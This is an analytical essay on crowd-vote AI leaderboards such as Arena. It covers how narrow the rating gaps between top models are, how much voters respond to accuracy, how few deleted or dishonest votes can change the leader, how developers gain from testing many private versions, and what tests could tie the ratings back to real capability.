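| 4 | Muse Wonder | By October 2026 | 1,512 ± 6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 1,507 ± 6 | 18,959 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,277 |
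| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,109 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1,502 ± 8 | 5,842 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | By October 2026 | 1,502 ± 5 | 22,920 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,030 |

Carbon leads Argon by 7 points, give or take 11, so the votes do not settle which model voters prefer. Carbon's 20-point lead over Opus 5.5, give or take 12, is unlikely to be chance. Each of these margins is roughly the square root of the sum of the two ratings' squared margins. Anthropic's Claude models hold places five to ten, and the votes cannot separate any two of them. Fable 5 is one point ahead of Opus 4.6, a model four months older, and was two points ahead in early September. Confirming a one-point lead would take about 950,000 decisive votes between the two models.

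The top of the ranking still changes. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) describes two changes of leader in about a month. Opus 5.5 took first place on 27 September with 1,509 points, Argon passed it four days later with 1,525, and Carbon arrived on 29 October with 1,528. But based on the November ratings, Opus 4.6, a model from February, would still win about 47 of every 100 votes against Carbon.

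Over longer periods, arena rankings broadly follow progress. On the list that Arena published on 22 November, GPT-3.5 Turbo is 346th, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 is 318th, the first GPT-4o is 236th and GPT-5 is 113th. But there are exceptions. The March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, is 101st, ahead of GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 is 108th, well below its predecessor, GPT-5.1, which is 79th.

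### Can voters tell one generation from the next?

Arena's ratings offer a blind test of whether people prefer a new generation to the last one. The rankings include five versions of Claude Opus that Anthropic released in 2026. The table gives the share of decisive votes that each should win against its predecessor. The first two rows use the November ratings, and the other two use ratings from 22 October.

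| Newer model | Older model | Newer model's lead | Predicted share for the newer model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | −2 points | 49.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 | −19 points | 47.3% |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | 9 points | 51.4% |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | 18 points | 52.6% |

The first difference is within the margin of error, but the other three are too large to be chance, so voters are not simply guessing. However, one of those three favors the older model. Something about Opus 4.8 made its answers less popular than those of Opus 4.7, and tens of thousands of votes were enough to detect it. Over the whole series, from February to September, the newest version scored just 4 points higher than the first.

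These percentages come from each model's results against all opponents, so direct votes between two versions could be more lopsided. Bakshi and colleagues found a 37% wider gap for such pairs, which would lower the share of Opus 4.8 against Opus 4.7 from 47.3% to about 46%.

### The same models on other tests

In at least one case, a close result on the text ranking seems to reflect similar capability. Voters rate Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 within two points of each other, and the two models are also close on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Opus 4.6 scores 155.6 and Opus 4.7 scores 156.3, with wide and almost identical margins of error, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

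Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 22 points on the text ranking, a smaller gap than their coding results imply. *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) lists Anthropic figures for SWE-bench Pro, where models fix problems in real software and automatic tests check the result. Fable 5 solved 80.3% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 69.2%. These scores can be converted to a rating gap by treating each task that only one model solves as a vote for that model. If the models' successes were independent, Fable 5 would win 64% of these votes, equivalent to a lead of about 104 Elo points. In practice, both models probably fail on many of the same hard tasks, which would make the implied lead larger.

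OpenAI's models also do better elsewhere than on the text ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. No OpenAI model is among the top 15 on the text ranking. Astra may be absent because OpenAI had not entered it, but GPT-6.1 Sol ranked 27th in October.

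That model is tenth on Arena's WebDev ranking, where visitors ask for a website or an app and compare the working results. WebDev also relies on votes from the public, but its gaps are much wider. The top 30 models span 185 points, compared with 45 on the text ranking. The same pairs of models show the difference:

| Lead of | Over | Text | WebDev |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Kimi K3 | 39 points | 111 points |
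| Gemini 4 Neon | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 29 points | 82 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 19 points | 139 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | −25 points | 53 points |

IT之家 warns readers not to compare scores between rankings. However, the gaps within each ranking can be compared as predicted win rates. Against Kimi K3.1 Pro, Fable 5.2 should win 53% of text votes and 69% of WebDev votes. Fable 5.2 ran at slightly different reasoning settings on the two rankings. But the models in the first two rows ran at the same settings on both, and their gaps are also wider on WebDev, at almost three times the size.

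Fable 5.2 does even better on Arena's agent ranking, which scores models on signals from longer work, including whether users confirm that a task succeeded. It scores 27.4% (±3.0 percentage points) there, compared with 19.1% (±2.1) for Opus 5.5. But it is eighth on the text ranking, five points behind Opus 5.5.

WebDev votes don't verify that a page works, however, and a good-looking page can hide faulty code. Opus 5.5 leads Neon by 55 points on WebDev, but one coding benchmark reverses their order. On CursorBench 4.1, which draws on 4,200 real developer sessions, Neon scored 65.4% and Opus 5.5 scored 58.1%, according to 杨. WebDev and CursorBench may test different kinds of programming, so both results could be right.

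### Why the text ratings are so close

One explanation is that strong models are about equally good at what most visitors ask for. If so, the text ranking works properly, but it measures something that has stopped improving much.

A milder version is that the models differ as much on some text requests as they do on WebDev, while votes on the rest split evenly. This would explain the first two rows of the table if about 36% of text votes were of the first kind. But the third row would require a share of only 14%, so no single mixture fits all three. No mixture of this kind fits the fourth row, because adding evenly split votes shrinks a gap without reversing it. Voters therefore prefer Carbon's everyday answers to those of Fable 5.2, which could be because of better content or because of style. The default text ratings already adjust for length and formatting, so a style effect would have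 to come from features that the adjustment misses, such as tone.

Arena has tried for years to find requests that separate strong models. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) presented a separate ranking based on visitors' more complex and demanding requests. In November 2025 the platform added Arena Expert, which counts only the hardest requests from expert users. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares 139 models on general and expert requests and recommends the expert ranking for telling leading models apart.

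Models can also rank differently on expert requests. traeai's summary of five laboratories' results describes Meta's Muse Spark as strong overall but weaker on expert tasks and mathematics, whereas GPT-5.5 was at its best on those. Everyday requests may hide real differences in capability, or experts and other visitors may have different tastes. There is no answer key to show which ranking is right.

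The best models still have room to improve. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Arena researcher Gostev (2026) lists rejecting false premises and satisfying expert users among the things that models still do badly. Voters can easily miss differences in how models handle false premises. If one model explains that the premise is wrong and another answers smoothly as if it were true, a voter who believes the premise may prefer the second.

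Two arenas with different voters can also order the same strong models differently. In September 2025, the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* ranked GPT-5 Chat first and Claude Opus 4.1 second. On Arena's November 2026 list, both versions of Opus 4.1 (86th and 92nd) are well ahead of GPT-5 Chat (126th). At most one of these orders can match verified capability, and the disagreement may come from differences in voters' requests and tastes.

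### How votes respond to accuracy

Researchers can find out directly what raters notice by measuring the quality of each answer separately and then seeing how much it affects the vote. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) did this in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, using 128,317 Arena votes from the summers of 2024 and 2025, covering 105 models. They had an AI judge, GLM 5.2, score each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated how accuracy, length, formatting, tone and the identity of the model each affected the vote.

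Their estimates give these win rates for an average user, when two answers are otherwise alike:

| Answers compared | First answer wins | Equivalent Elo lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy 3 against accuracy 1 | 83% | 278 points |
| Accuracy 7 against accuracy 3 | 73% | 175 points |
| Accuracy 10 against accuracy 7 | 57% | 50 points |
| One standard deviation longer, same accuracy | 60% | 68 points |

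Votes respond strongly to gross errors but only weakly to the difference between a good answer and a perfect one, much as perceived quality levels off in the earlier example of six systems. Near the top of the scale, a typical difference in length affects votes more than a three-point difference in accuracy.

The table is limited by its reliance on one model's judgment of accuracy. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed about 81% of the time on whether an answer's accuracy was low, middling or high, but the two models often disagreed about middling answers. If some answers scored 7 were really as good as those scored 10, voters were right to treat them alike, and the 57% understates how well voters can tell good answers from perfect ones.

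Even a flawless rater would learn little about two models from a single pair of answers. In these data, differences between models account for only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the rest is variation between answers from the same model. If one model's answers scored one point higher for accuracy on average, and scores followed a bell curve, its answer would be more accurate in only about 60% of comparisons. A voter who always picked the more accurate answer would then give that model a lead of about 70 rating points.

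In many comparisons, the two answers don't differ in accuracy. The judge gave 40% of answers a perfect 10 and another 16% a 9, and the models were one to two years older than today's top models. Comparisons in which both answers are fully correct have probably become more common since then. Voters can't decide these on accuracy, so they must choose on some other basis, declare a tie or reject both answers.

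Fradkin and colleagues also compared votes with an independent measure of capability, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages seven benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming. When two answers had the same judged accuracy and style, a model that scored ten points higher on the index had a win rate of about 53%, equivalent to a lead of 21 Elo points. Ten points is a substantial difference, since the models' scores averaged 44 with a standard deviation of 14.

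This figure is the closest the Arena data come to an outside estimate of γ, but it leaves out the benefit capable models get from writing more accurate and better-formatted answers. In a simpler version of the analysis, the link with the index was about twice as strong before Fradkin and colleagues adjusted for the answers' characteristics. If the same holds for the main estimate, ten index points correspond to about 40 Elo points in total.

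The paper presents the result as a description, not as the effect of capability, because models with high benchmark scores may also have had more training for conversation. The coefficient is also an average over 105 models of very different strength, so it would not show if votes tracked the index closely among weak models and hardly at all among the best.

Ratings can also be close because users' strong preferences cancel out. An estimated 46% of users dislike emoji and 42% prefer an answer without a table, although the average user slightly likes both. An estimated 16% give accuracy no weight, though this figure assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. If each user had to choose one of ten leading models from 2025, more than half would be better served by a model other than the one that best suits the average user. Choosing the best answer for each user and request is predicted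 to beat always using the overall favorite in 65% of comparisons, but the chosen models would have lower benchmark scores on average (63 against 70).

### Harsher voters, same preferences

If raters were losing the ability to tell models apart, their votes on an unchanged pair of models should become more even over time. Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only models that stayed the same throughout, such as dated versions of GPT-4 and models with published weights, which left 2,231 pairs. They compared votes over time only within each pair, so the arrival of better models could not create a trend by changing which models were matched.

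| Outcome | Average | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

Voters rejected both answers much more often over time. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes both in mid-to-late 2023 and in February to August 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. But when voters did choose a winner, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the beginning.

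The change seems to come from the voters. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in 28 ways, such as adjusting for the language and difficulty of the requests, or looking only within the periods between changes to the website. Every analysis showed a monthly rise, ranging from 0.97 to 2.61 percentage points. The rise also appeared within individual voters, identified by network address. When the same voter judged the same pair at least a month later, they were harsher by 2.3 points a month. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

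Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge answers against a standard formed by all the AI they have used, and that this standard rises as models improve. Voters were no harsher on a pair just after seeing a strong model, so the standard appears to move slowly. Across the whole platform, the average model gained 245 rating points over 15 months, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

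The flat last row of the table counts against a general loss of discrimination in 2024. If γ had halved, the stronger model's share would have fallen from about 66.5% to 58.5%. The 95% interval for the change in that share over the 7.4 months of 2024 data runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points. A fall of 1.9 points would mean that γ dropped by about 12%, so a much larger drop is unlikely. Ties also did not become more common, as they might have if more voters saw no difference between the models.

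A loss of discrimination could have escaped notice if people who had been guessing stopped picking a winner. Suppose the share of decisive votes fell from 70% to 56%, roughly what the 2024 trend implies, and all the lost votes had been guesses. The remaining voters would be better informed on average, so the stronger model's share should have risen from 66.5% to about 71%. A flat share would mean that those voters had become worse at telling the models apart. This case is extreme because people who reject both answers have often noticed real flaws, but the vote totals do not rule out a partial version of it.

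The trend is less clear before 2024. The stronger model's share fell during the first months of the data to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. The early months had few votes on a small set of models, so the starting point is uncertain.

The gap between two models' ratings can narrow when voters become harsher, even if nobody's preferences change. Chen and colleagues decided which model was stronger using ratings that count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. If the stronger model wins 66.5% of decisive votes, 70% of votes are decisive, and the rest count as half a win for each model, it leads by 82 points. If only 56% are decisive, its lead falls to 65. A shrinking gap on a leaderboard that scores votes this way may therefore mean that voters have become more demanding.

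The result is weaker evidence about today's strongest models. The data end in August 2024, before the first reasoning models, and models have since overtaken most people on many more tasks. The analysis also follows fixed pairs of models, so it can show that people in August 2024 could still tell GPT-4 from a weaker 2023 model, but not whether they could separate the newest models equally well. New pairs can become too hard for raters even if they judge the old pairs as well as before.

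"Stronger" also means only that a model had the higher rating from the same votes. To check that this did not create the flat trend, Chen and colleagues estimated the ratings in alternate weeks and applied them to votes in the other weeks. This accounts for chance but not for a bias shared by both sets of votes. If voters consistently preferred the model with longer answers, that model would count as the stronger one and its share would be just as flat.

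### How far voters agree with experts

Checking whether arena votes track capability requires an outside comparison. The best-known one, from 2024, compared public votes with the judgments of two graduate students who looked up the facts. Across two pairs of models, the voters agreed with the students 72% to 83% of the time. People often cite these figures as evidence that crowd votes are about as good as expert judgments.

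The figures are less reassuring when one model wins most of the time, because two groups will then often agree by chance. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13b so often that the public and the students would have picked the same answer in 73% to 74% of cases even if they had responded to completely different features of the answers. The actual rates were 73% and 78%. The two students agreed with each other 90% of the time, compared with the 79% expected by chance.

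So the students noticed many of the same things in individual answers, but there is little sign that the public did. Voters and students did prefer the same model overall, which is what matters for a ranking. With only 160 votes, each agreement rate has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a modest amount of real agreement. If two models were 20 points apart, raters would agree only about 50% of the time by chance, so their agreement rate would be far more informative.

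Newer arenas collect votes from people with specialized tasks. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for data analysis. Users upload their own data and a question, and two models each produce a full report with code, charts and conclusions. In four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model appeared in about 340 comparisons on average, so the ratings are uncertain by about 40 points either way.

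DSArena's users know their own data and what they want to learn from it, which gives them an advantage over casual visitors to a chat arena, but they are not necessarily experts in statistics. They most often said they chose a report because it was more complete. Reports with more figures and tables had higher odds of winning, as did reports that took longer to produce, even after adjusting for which model wrote them.

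The study compares these users' choices with those of three AI judges on 500 of the same pairs. Users chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often. The judges more often favored reports produced with more tool use, and in explaining their choices they stressed validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions.

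A chart can be the clearest way to answer a user's question, and a judge that praises validation may not have checked that the validation was sound, so we can't conclude that the judges looked at substance and the users at presentation. Testing whether the judges or the users chose better would require reports with known mistakes, or data questions with known answers.

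## Why narrow gaps make a leaderboard easy to tip

Anything that adds 10 points to a system's rating can lift it past a rival 5 points ahead, but not one 200 points ahead. The same gain moves a system up more places when ratings are closer together. Ten extra points would lift a typical model about six places on Arena's text ranking, where the top 30 models span 45 points, but only one or two on the more spread-out WebDev ranking. When ratings are close, a few odd votes can change the order, and so can the number of versions a developer tests privately.

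### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes someone would have to delete from an arena's records to change the leader. Because trying every combination of votes would take far too long, they fitted the Bradley–Terry model once and estimated how much the gap between two models would change if each vote counted slightly less. They then deleted the votes that contributed most to the leader's advantage, refitted the model and checked whether the order had changed. Refitting confirmed every reversal they report, but the search can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the leader.

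| Source of the comparisons | Deletions that changed the leader | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were preview versions of GPT-4. Both deleted votes were losses by one of them to much weaker models, though GPT-5.1 later compared the answers and rated GPT-4's clearly better. Upsets like these affect the ratings more because a vote's effect depends on how far the result differs from the prediction. If a model is predicted to win 90% of its votes against an opponent, a loss moves its rating nine times as far as a win.

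Even an upset moves a rating very little. For a model with 5,000 votes and a 70% win rate, deleting one upset loss adds about 0.15 points. Two votes can change the leader only if the top two models are a fraction of a point apart.

Random deletions lead to the same conclusion. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. Deleting that many votes typically shifts a gap by a tenth of its standard error, so the lead must have been smaller than that. Being 95% confident in the leader requires a lead of about two standard errors. The two versions of GPT-4 were effectively tied, and a fresh sample of the same size would have been almost as likely to put the other one first.

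Changing the leader took 38 deletions after the runner-up's games were removed, and 63 after the games of the second- to fifth-placed models were removed. Huang and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that the top models are so closely matched that annotators cannot reliably separate them on the requests people submit. But a ranking can be fragile even without unreliable raters. In basketball the score decides every game, and 17 deletions were still enough. MT-Bench, the sturdiest of the AI rankings, used expert raters and carefully designed questions, which Huang and colleagues see as likely reasons for its stability. It also compared only six models, so its top two may have been further apart.

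A small percentage of deleted votes is not alarming in itself. The table shows the leader's wins minus its losses in 10,000 decisive votes between two models. Deleting that many of the leader's wins would produce a tie.

| Lead in Elo points | Leader's surplus of wins | Could the lead easily be chance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29 | Yes |
| 5 | 144 | Yes |
| 10 | 288 | No |
| 100 | 2,800 | No |

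With 10,000 votes between two models, a lead is statistically significant once the leader's wins exceed its losses by more than 196, or about 2% of the votes. With a million votes, the threshold is 1,960, or about 0.2%. Deleting a tiny share of hand-picked votes in a large arena can therefore overturn a statistically significant lead.

Rankings that account for margins of error are harder to tip. When models with overlapping confidence intervals could share a rank, Huang and colleagues needed 29 deletions instead of two to change which models were in first place. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that, across seven sets of comparisons, lifting a model above its neighbor by more than their margins of error took on average 13 times as many changes as just swapping the two.

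### The best of 27 versions

A developer that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest-rated one gets a rating that is partly luck. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models which company had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, before its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. These counts are approximate because the models' answers are not always correct.

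Suppose all 27 versions are equally strong and each rating has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve averages 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-rated version looks about 10 points better than it is. The table gives the expected exaggeration for other cases. Its vote counts assume closely matched opponents.

| Versions tested | 1,200 votes each (standard error 10) | 4,800 votes each (standard error 5) | 19,000 votes each (standard error 2.5) |
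| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points | 6 points |

Arena replied that the effect is small, at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes arrive. The same arithmetic gives about 14 points for that case, which roughly agrees with Arena's estimate. But 11 points is significant when gaps are narrow, and in November 2026 only seven points separated first from second place.

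The exaggeration shrinks as fresh votes arrive. If the best of 27 versions keeps its 4,800 test votes, 2,000 fresh votes reduce the expected error from 10 points to 7, and reducing it to 1 takes about 43,000. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer that could withdraw the lower score would still have gained four places from that noise.

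Real versions also differ in their true ratings. Suppose those ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the standard error is again 5. The best of 27 would then score about 22 points above the average version, of which 18 would be real and 4 luck. Arena argues that helping developers find their best models is good, but "best" means most popular with voters. If the versions are equally capable and differ mainly in tone and formatting, the 18 points reflect style, and fresh votes will not remove them.

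Publishing every score would stop developers from hiding failures, but it would not remove the advantage of entering many versions. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that a developer can gain by entering copies of one model, even if every copy stays on the public list and the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Each copy gets its own random set of votes, and the developer needs only one copy to score high by chance.

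Entering several copies of a model helps more when the competition is close. If a model is truly 10 points behind the leader and each rating has a standard error of 5, one copy has an 8% chance of ranking above the leader, and the best of ten has a 34% chance. If the model is 50 points behind, even ten copies have practically no chance. When Hays and colleagues wrote, Arena's top model was winning only 58% of votes against the one in 20th place.

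Arena still lets developers test several versions of a model before release. Its April 2026 policy allows all developers to do so, subject to the system's constraints.

### Who meets whom, and who is missing

If votes do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, the order of two systems can depend on a third. Suppose raters compare every pair equally often. A narrowly beats B, but B wins 64% of its votes against a weaker system, C, while A wins 60%.

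| | A beats B in 51% of votes | A beats B in 60% of votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C is in the ranking | B leads by 5 points | A leads by 38 points |
| C is not in the ranking | A leads by 7 points | A leads by 70 points |

Removing C changes the ratings in both cases, but it reverses the order only when A and B are close.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured this effect in the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes. When they removed the model that most influenced the overall order and all its votes, about 6% of the total, 28 of the other 63 models changed places, one by ten places. Some of that movement may come from having fewer votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues checked for this in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), using a similar set of about 100,000 votes. Including or excluding one family of models moved others by one to four places. Deleting the same number of votes at random explained part of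 that movement, but not all.

How often a platform shows each model matters for the same reason. Singh and colleagues found that individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from the small company Reka appeared in more than 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

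*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for unequal exposure by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to the chance that its pair would meet. More votes alone would not remove the distortion. Arena also reweights its votes, but there are no votes to reweight when two models never meet, and reweighting does not determine which models belong in the ranking. Among equally strong models, those with the fewest votes are also the most likely to rank at the very top or bottom by chance.

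When models are retired, some pairs are never compared. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of 243 public models that the platform had practically stopped showing, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's results come from an older mix of requests, and the mix changes. The share of requests in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a model that is unusually good at Russian may have been retired too early to benefit. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a public list of retired models from June 2025, but the list does not provide the missing comparisons.

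### Votes cast to move a model

Dishonest votes shift scores by the same arithmetic as missing votes, so a few can erase a narrow lead. Fleisig and colleagues found that raising a model by two or three places usually took fewer than 2% of the votes in their data. The easiest models to raise were those just below a tight cluster, where a few extra points move a model past several others. Models already near the top were harder to move, partly because they had more votes. In Oyarhoseini and colleagues' data, nine added votes were enough to change the leader, but the top two models were almost tied to begin with.

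Tipping the ranking on a larger arena takes more dishonest votes, roughly in proportion to the arena's size. Two percent of the votes on Arena's text ranking in November 2026 would be about 185,000. Both studies used released votes and did not try to influence a live site, so they show how sensitive the rankings are but not how many dishonest votes would get past a platform's checks.

### When a wrong order matters

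A fragile order among nearly equal models may do little harm. If the leader is seven points ahead, someone who picks the second-placed model gets the less popular answer in about 51 comparisons out of 100 instead of 49. Arena now publishes a rank spread for each model, which gives the best and worst places that the confidence intervals allow. On its mathematics ranking in October 2026, according to Sargent and colleagues, the top model's spread ran from 1 to 29. The votes were enough to identify a large group of contenders but gave almost no information about the order within it. The harm comes mainly from people who ignore the spread, such as an investor who treats first place as proof of a technical lead.

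Putting the wrong group of models on top is a more serious error, but it requires a larger influence. If one model trails another by 100 points over 10,000 votes, about 2,800 votes would have to be deleted to bring them level, and picking the best of 27 equal versions would add only 10 points. An influence that affects most votes can move a model much further. The Llama 4 version that Meta tuned for voters ranked 30 places above the one it released.

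Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by training on an arena's data. They trained three copies of a small model that differed only in their share of arena data. An AI judge then compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B on 500 difficult requests from the arena. The copy trained without arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the one trained on 70% arena data won 49.9%, a gain of about 200 Elo points. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that an AI judge scoring a fixed set of questions differs from live voting, so the gain in live votes could be different. But even a quarter of the measured gain would exceed the 45 points between first and 30th place on the text ranking.

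Models with nearly equal ratings may not be nearly equal in capability, so a fragile order at the top can matter. If raters' discrimination has fallen to a quarter, as in the earlier example, a capability gain once worth 40 points adds only 10. The luck in choosing the best of 27 versions is enough to cancel that gain.

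## How to test a ranking and restore its link to capability

A tester needs more than the votes to tell whether raters are guessing, rewarding style or slightly favoring the more capable system. The tester could add a second opinion on the same answers, a known error or a verified result, for example. The table lists the expected outcomes of five tests.

| Test | Raters are guessing | Votes follow style | A weakened order survives |
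| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New raters judge the same two answers | They agree with the earlier vote half the time | They agree clearly more than half the time | They agree slightly more than half the time |
| One answer contains a planted error | The correct answer wins 50% of votes | It wins 50% if both look alike, and less if the flawed one looks better | It wins somewhat more than 50% |
| Experts and the public vote separately | The public's gaps are close to zero | The two groups order the systems differently | Both groups give the same order, with wider gaps among experts |
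| Ratings against verified results | No link | Little or no link among systems with similar style | A positive link, but each gain in capability adds few points |
| Results between systems far apart | Close to 50% everywhere | Can match the predictions perfectly | Can match, or fall short if some votes are guesses |

### Repeat votes on the same answers

A platform can save a pair of answers and show it to new raters to see how often they agree. If everyone guesses, two raters agree half the time. If 90% of raters would choose the same answer, two of them agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The agreement rate across many pairs helps explain why two systems are tied. It would be 50% if raters can't tell any of the systems' answers apart, and 82% if 90% of raters prefer one system on half of the requests and the other system on the rest.

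Repeat votes, however, are an inefficient way to detect a small difference between systems. If the better system has a 51.8% chance of winning every comparison, two raters agree only 50.06% of the time. Distinguishing that agreement rate from chance would take about 4.7 million repeated comparisons, whereas about 6,060 ordinary votes would distinguish the 51.8% win rate from 50%. High agreement can also come from shared taste as easily as from good judgment of quality.

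The repeat should reverse the order of the answers. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that showing both orders separates a judge's real preference from a fixed preference for one position. Suppose an AI judge chooses answer A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when A comes second. As log-odds, those rates are 1.39 and −0.41. Their average, 0.49, is the preference for A itself, equivalent to a 62% win rate. Half their difference, 0.90, is the advantage of coming first.

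Raters also need the option of a tie. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices give no information about how many comparisons were really ties. For example, a 60–40 split can occur whether every rater had a preference or most had none.

### Planted errors

A more informative test starts with an answer that the tester knows to be correct. The tester introduces one error into a copy without changing its length or layout, then asks raters to choose between the two versions. Because only the substance differs, the share of raters who choose the correct version directly measures how well they can detect the error. Repeating the test with increasingly subtle errors shows where raters start to guess.

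The tester can also vary the style. Suppose the correct version wins 60% of votes when both versions look alike, but only 45% when the flawed version is longer and better formatted. In Elo points, the correct version leads by 70 in the first comparison and trails by 35 in the second. The error therefore lowers an answer's rating by 70 points and the better style raises it by 105, so a system could gain more by improving its style than by removing errors of this kind.

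A planted error may be easier to notice than a natural one. When a model makes a mistake early in a calculation, the later steps usually follow from it, so nothing looks out of place. But a number that a tester changes by hand may contradict the next line. Testers can reduce this problem by using real mistakes from models, provided someone can verify which answer is correct.

When nobody can verify the answers, testers can still enter one of known origin. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran an arena in which models proposed hypotheses from incomplete evidence and an AI judge compared the proposals. They also anonymously entered a reference set that automated agents had extracted from human experts' documents. Three of the 15 models ranked above it: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These models may have proposed better hypotheses than the experts,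 but the judge may also have preferred the way models write, or the extraction may have weakened the experts' ideas. Entering a copy of the reference set with planted flaws would help show whether the judge was responding to substance.

### Experts and the public

If the public perceives the same quality as experts but less sharply, the experts' rating gaps should all be wider than the public's by the same factor. A preference for style changes some gaps more than others and can reverse some of them. The table shows both patterns for four systems.

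| Voters | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | C's lead over D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Experts, if the public is only less sharp | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Experts, if the public also rewards style | 40 | −15 | 60 |

To compare expert and public rankings, both groups must judge the same answers. Experts on an open platform tend to ask harder questions, so their ratings could differ from the public's even if the two groups judged identically. The comparison also can't detect any bias that experts and the public share, and if experts rank the systems in a different order from the public, that may reflect a difference in taste.

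### Verified tasks and distant pairs

A platform can mix questions with known answers into its ordinary requests without telling raters which ones they are. When exactly one of two responses is correct, the share of votes for it shows how well raters recognize correctness. The platform can measure this share separately for the strongest systems, whose responses raters are most likely to have trouble judging.

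A high correlation between ratings and verified results across a whole leaderboard is weak evidence that the ratings order the top systems correctly. Suppose a rating is the sum of a capability effect, with a standard deviation of 200 points across all systems, and an unrelated style effect with a standard deviation of 66. The correlation between rating and capability is then 0.95. If the capability effect has a standard deviation of only 20 points among the top systems, and the style effect still has one of 66, the correlation among those systems is 0.29. The ratings would put about 59% of pairs of top systems in the right order.

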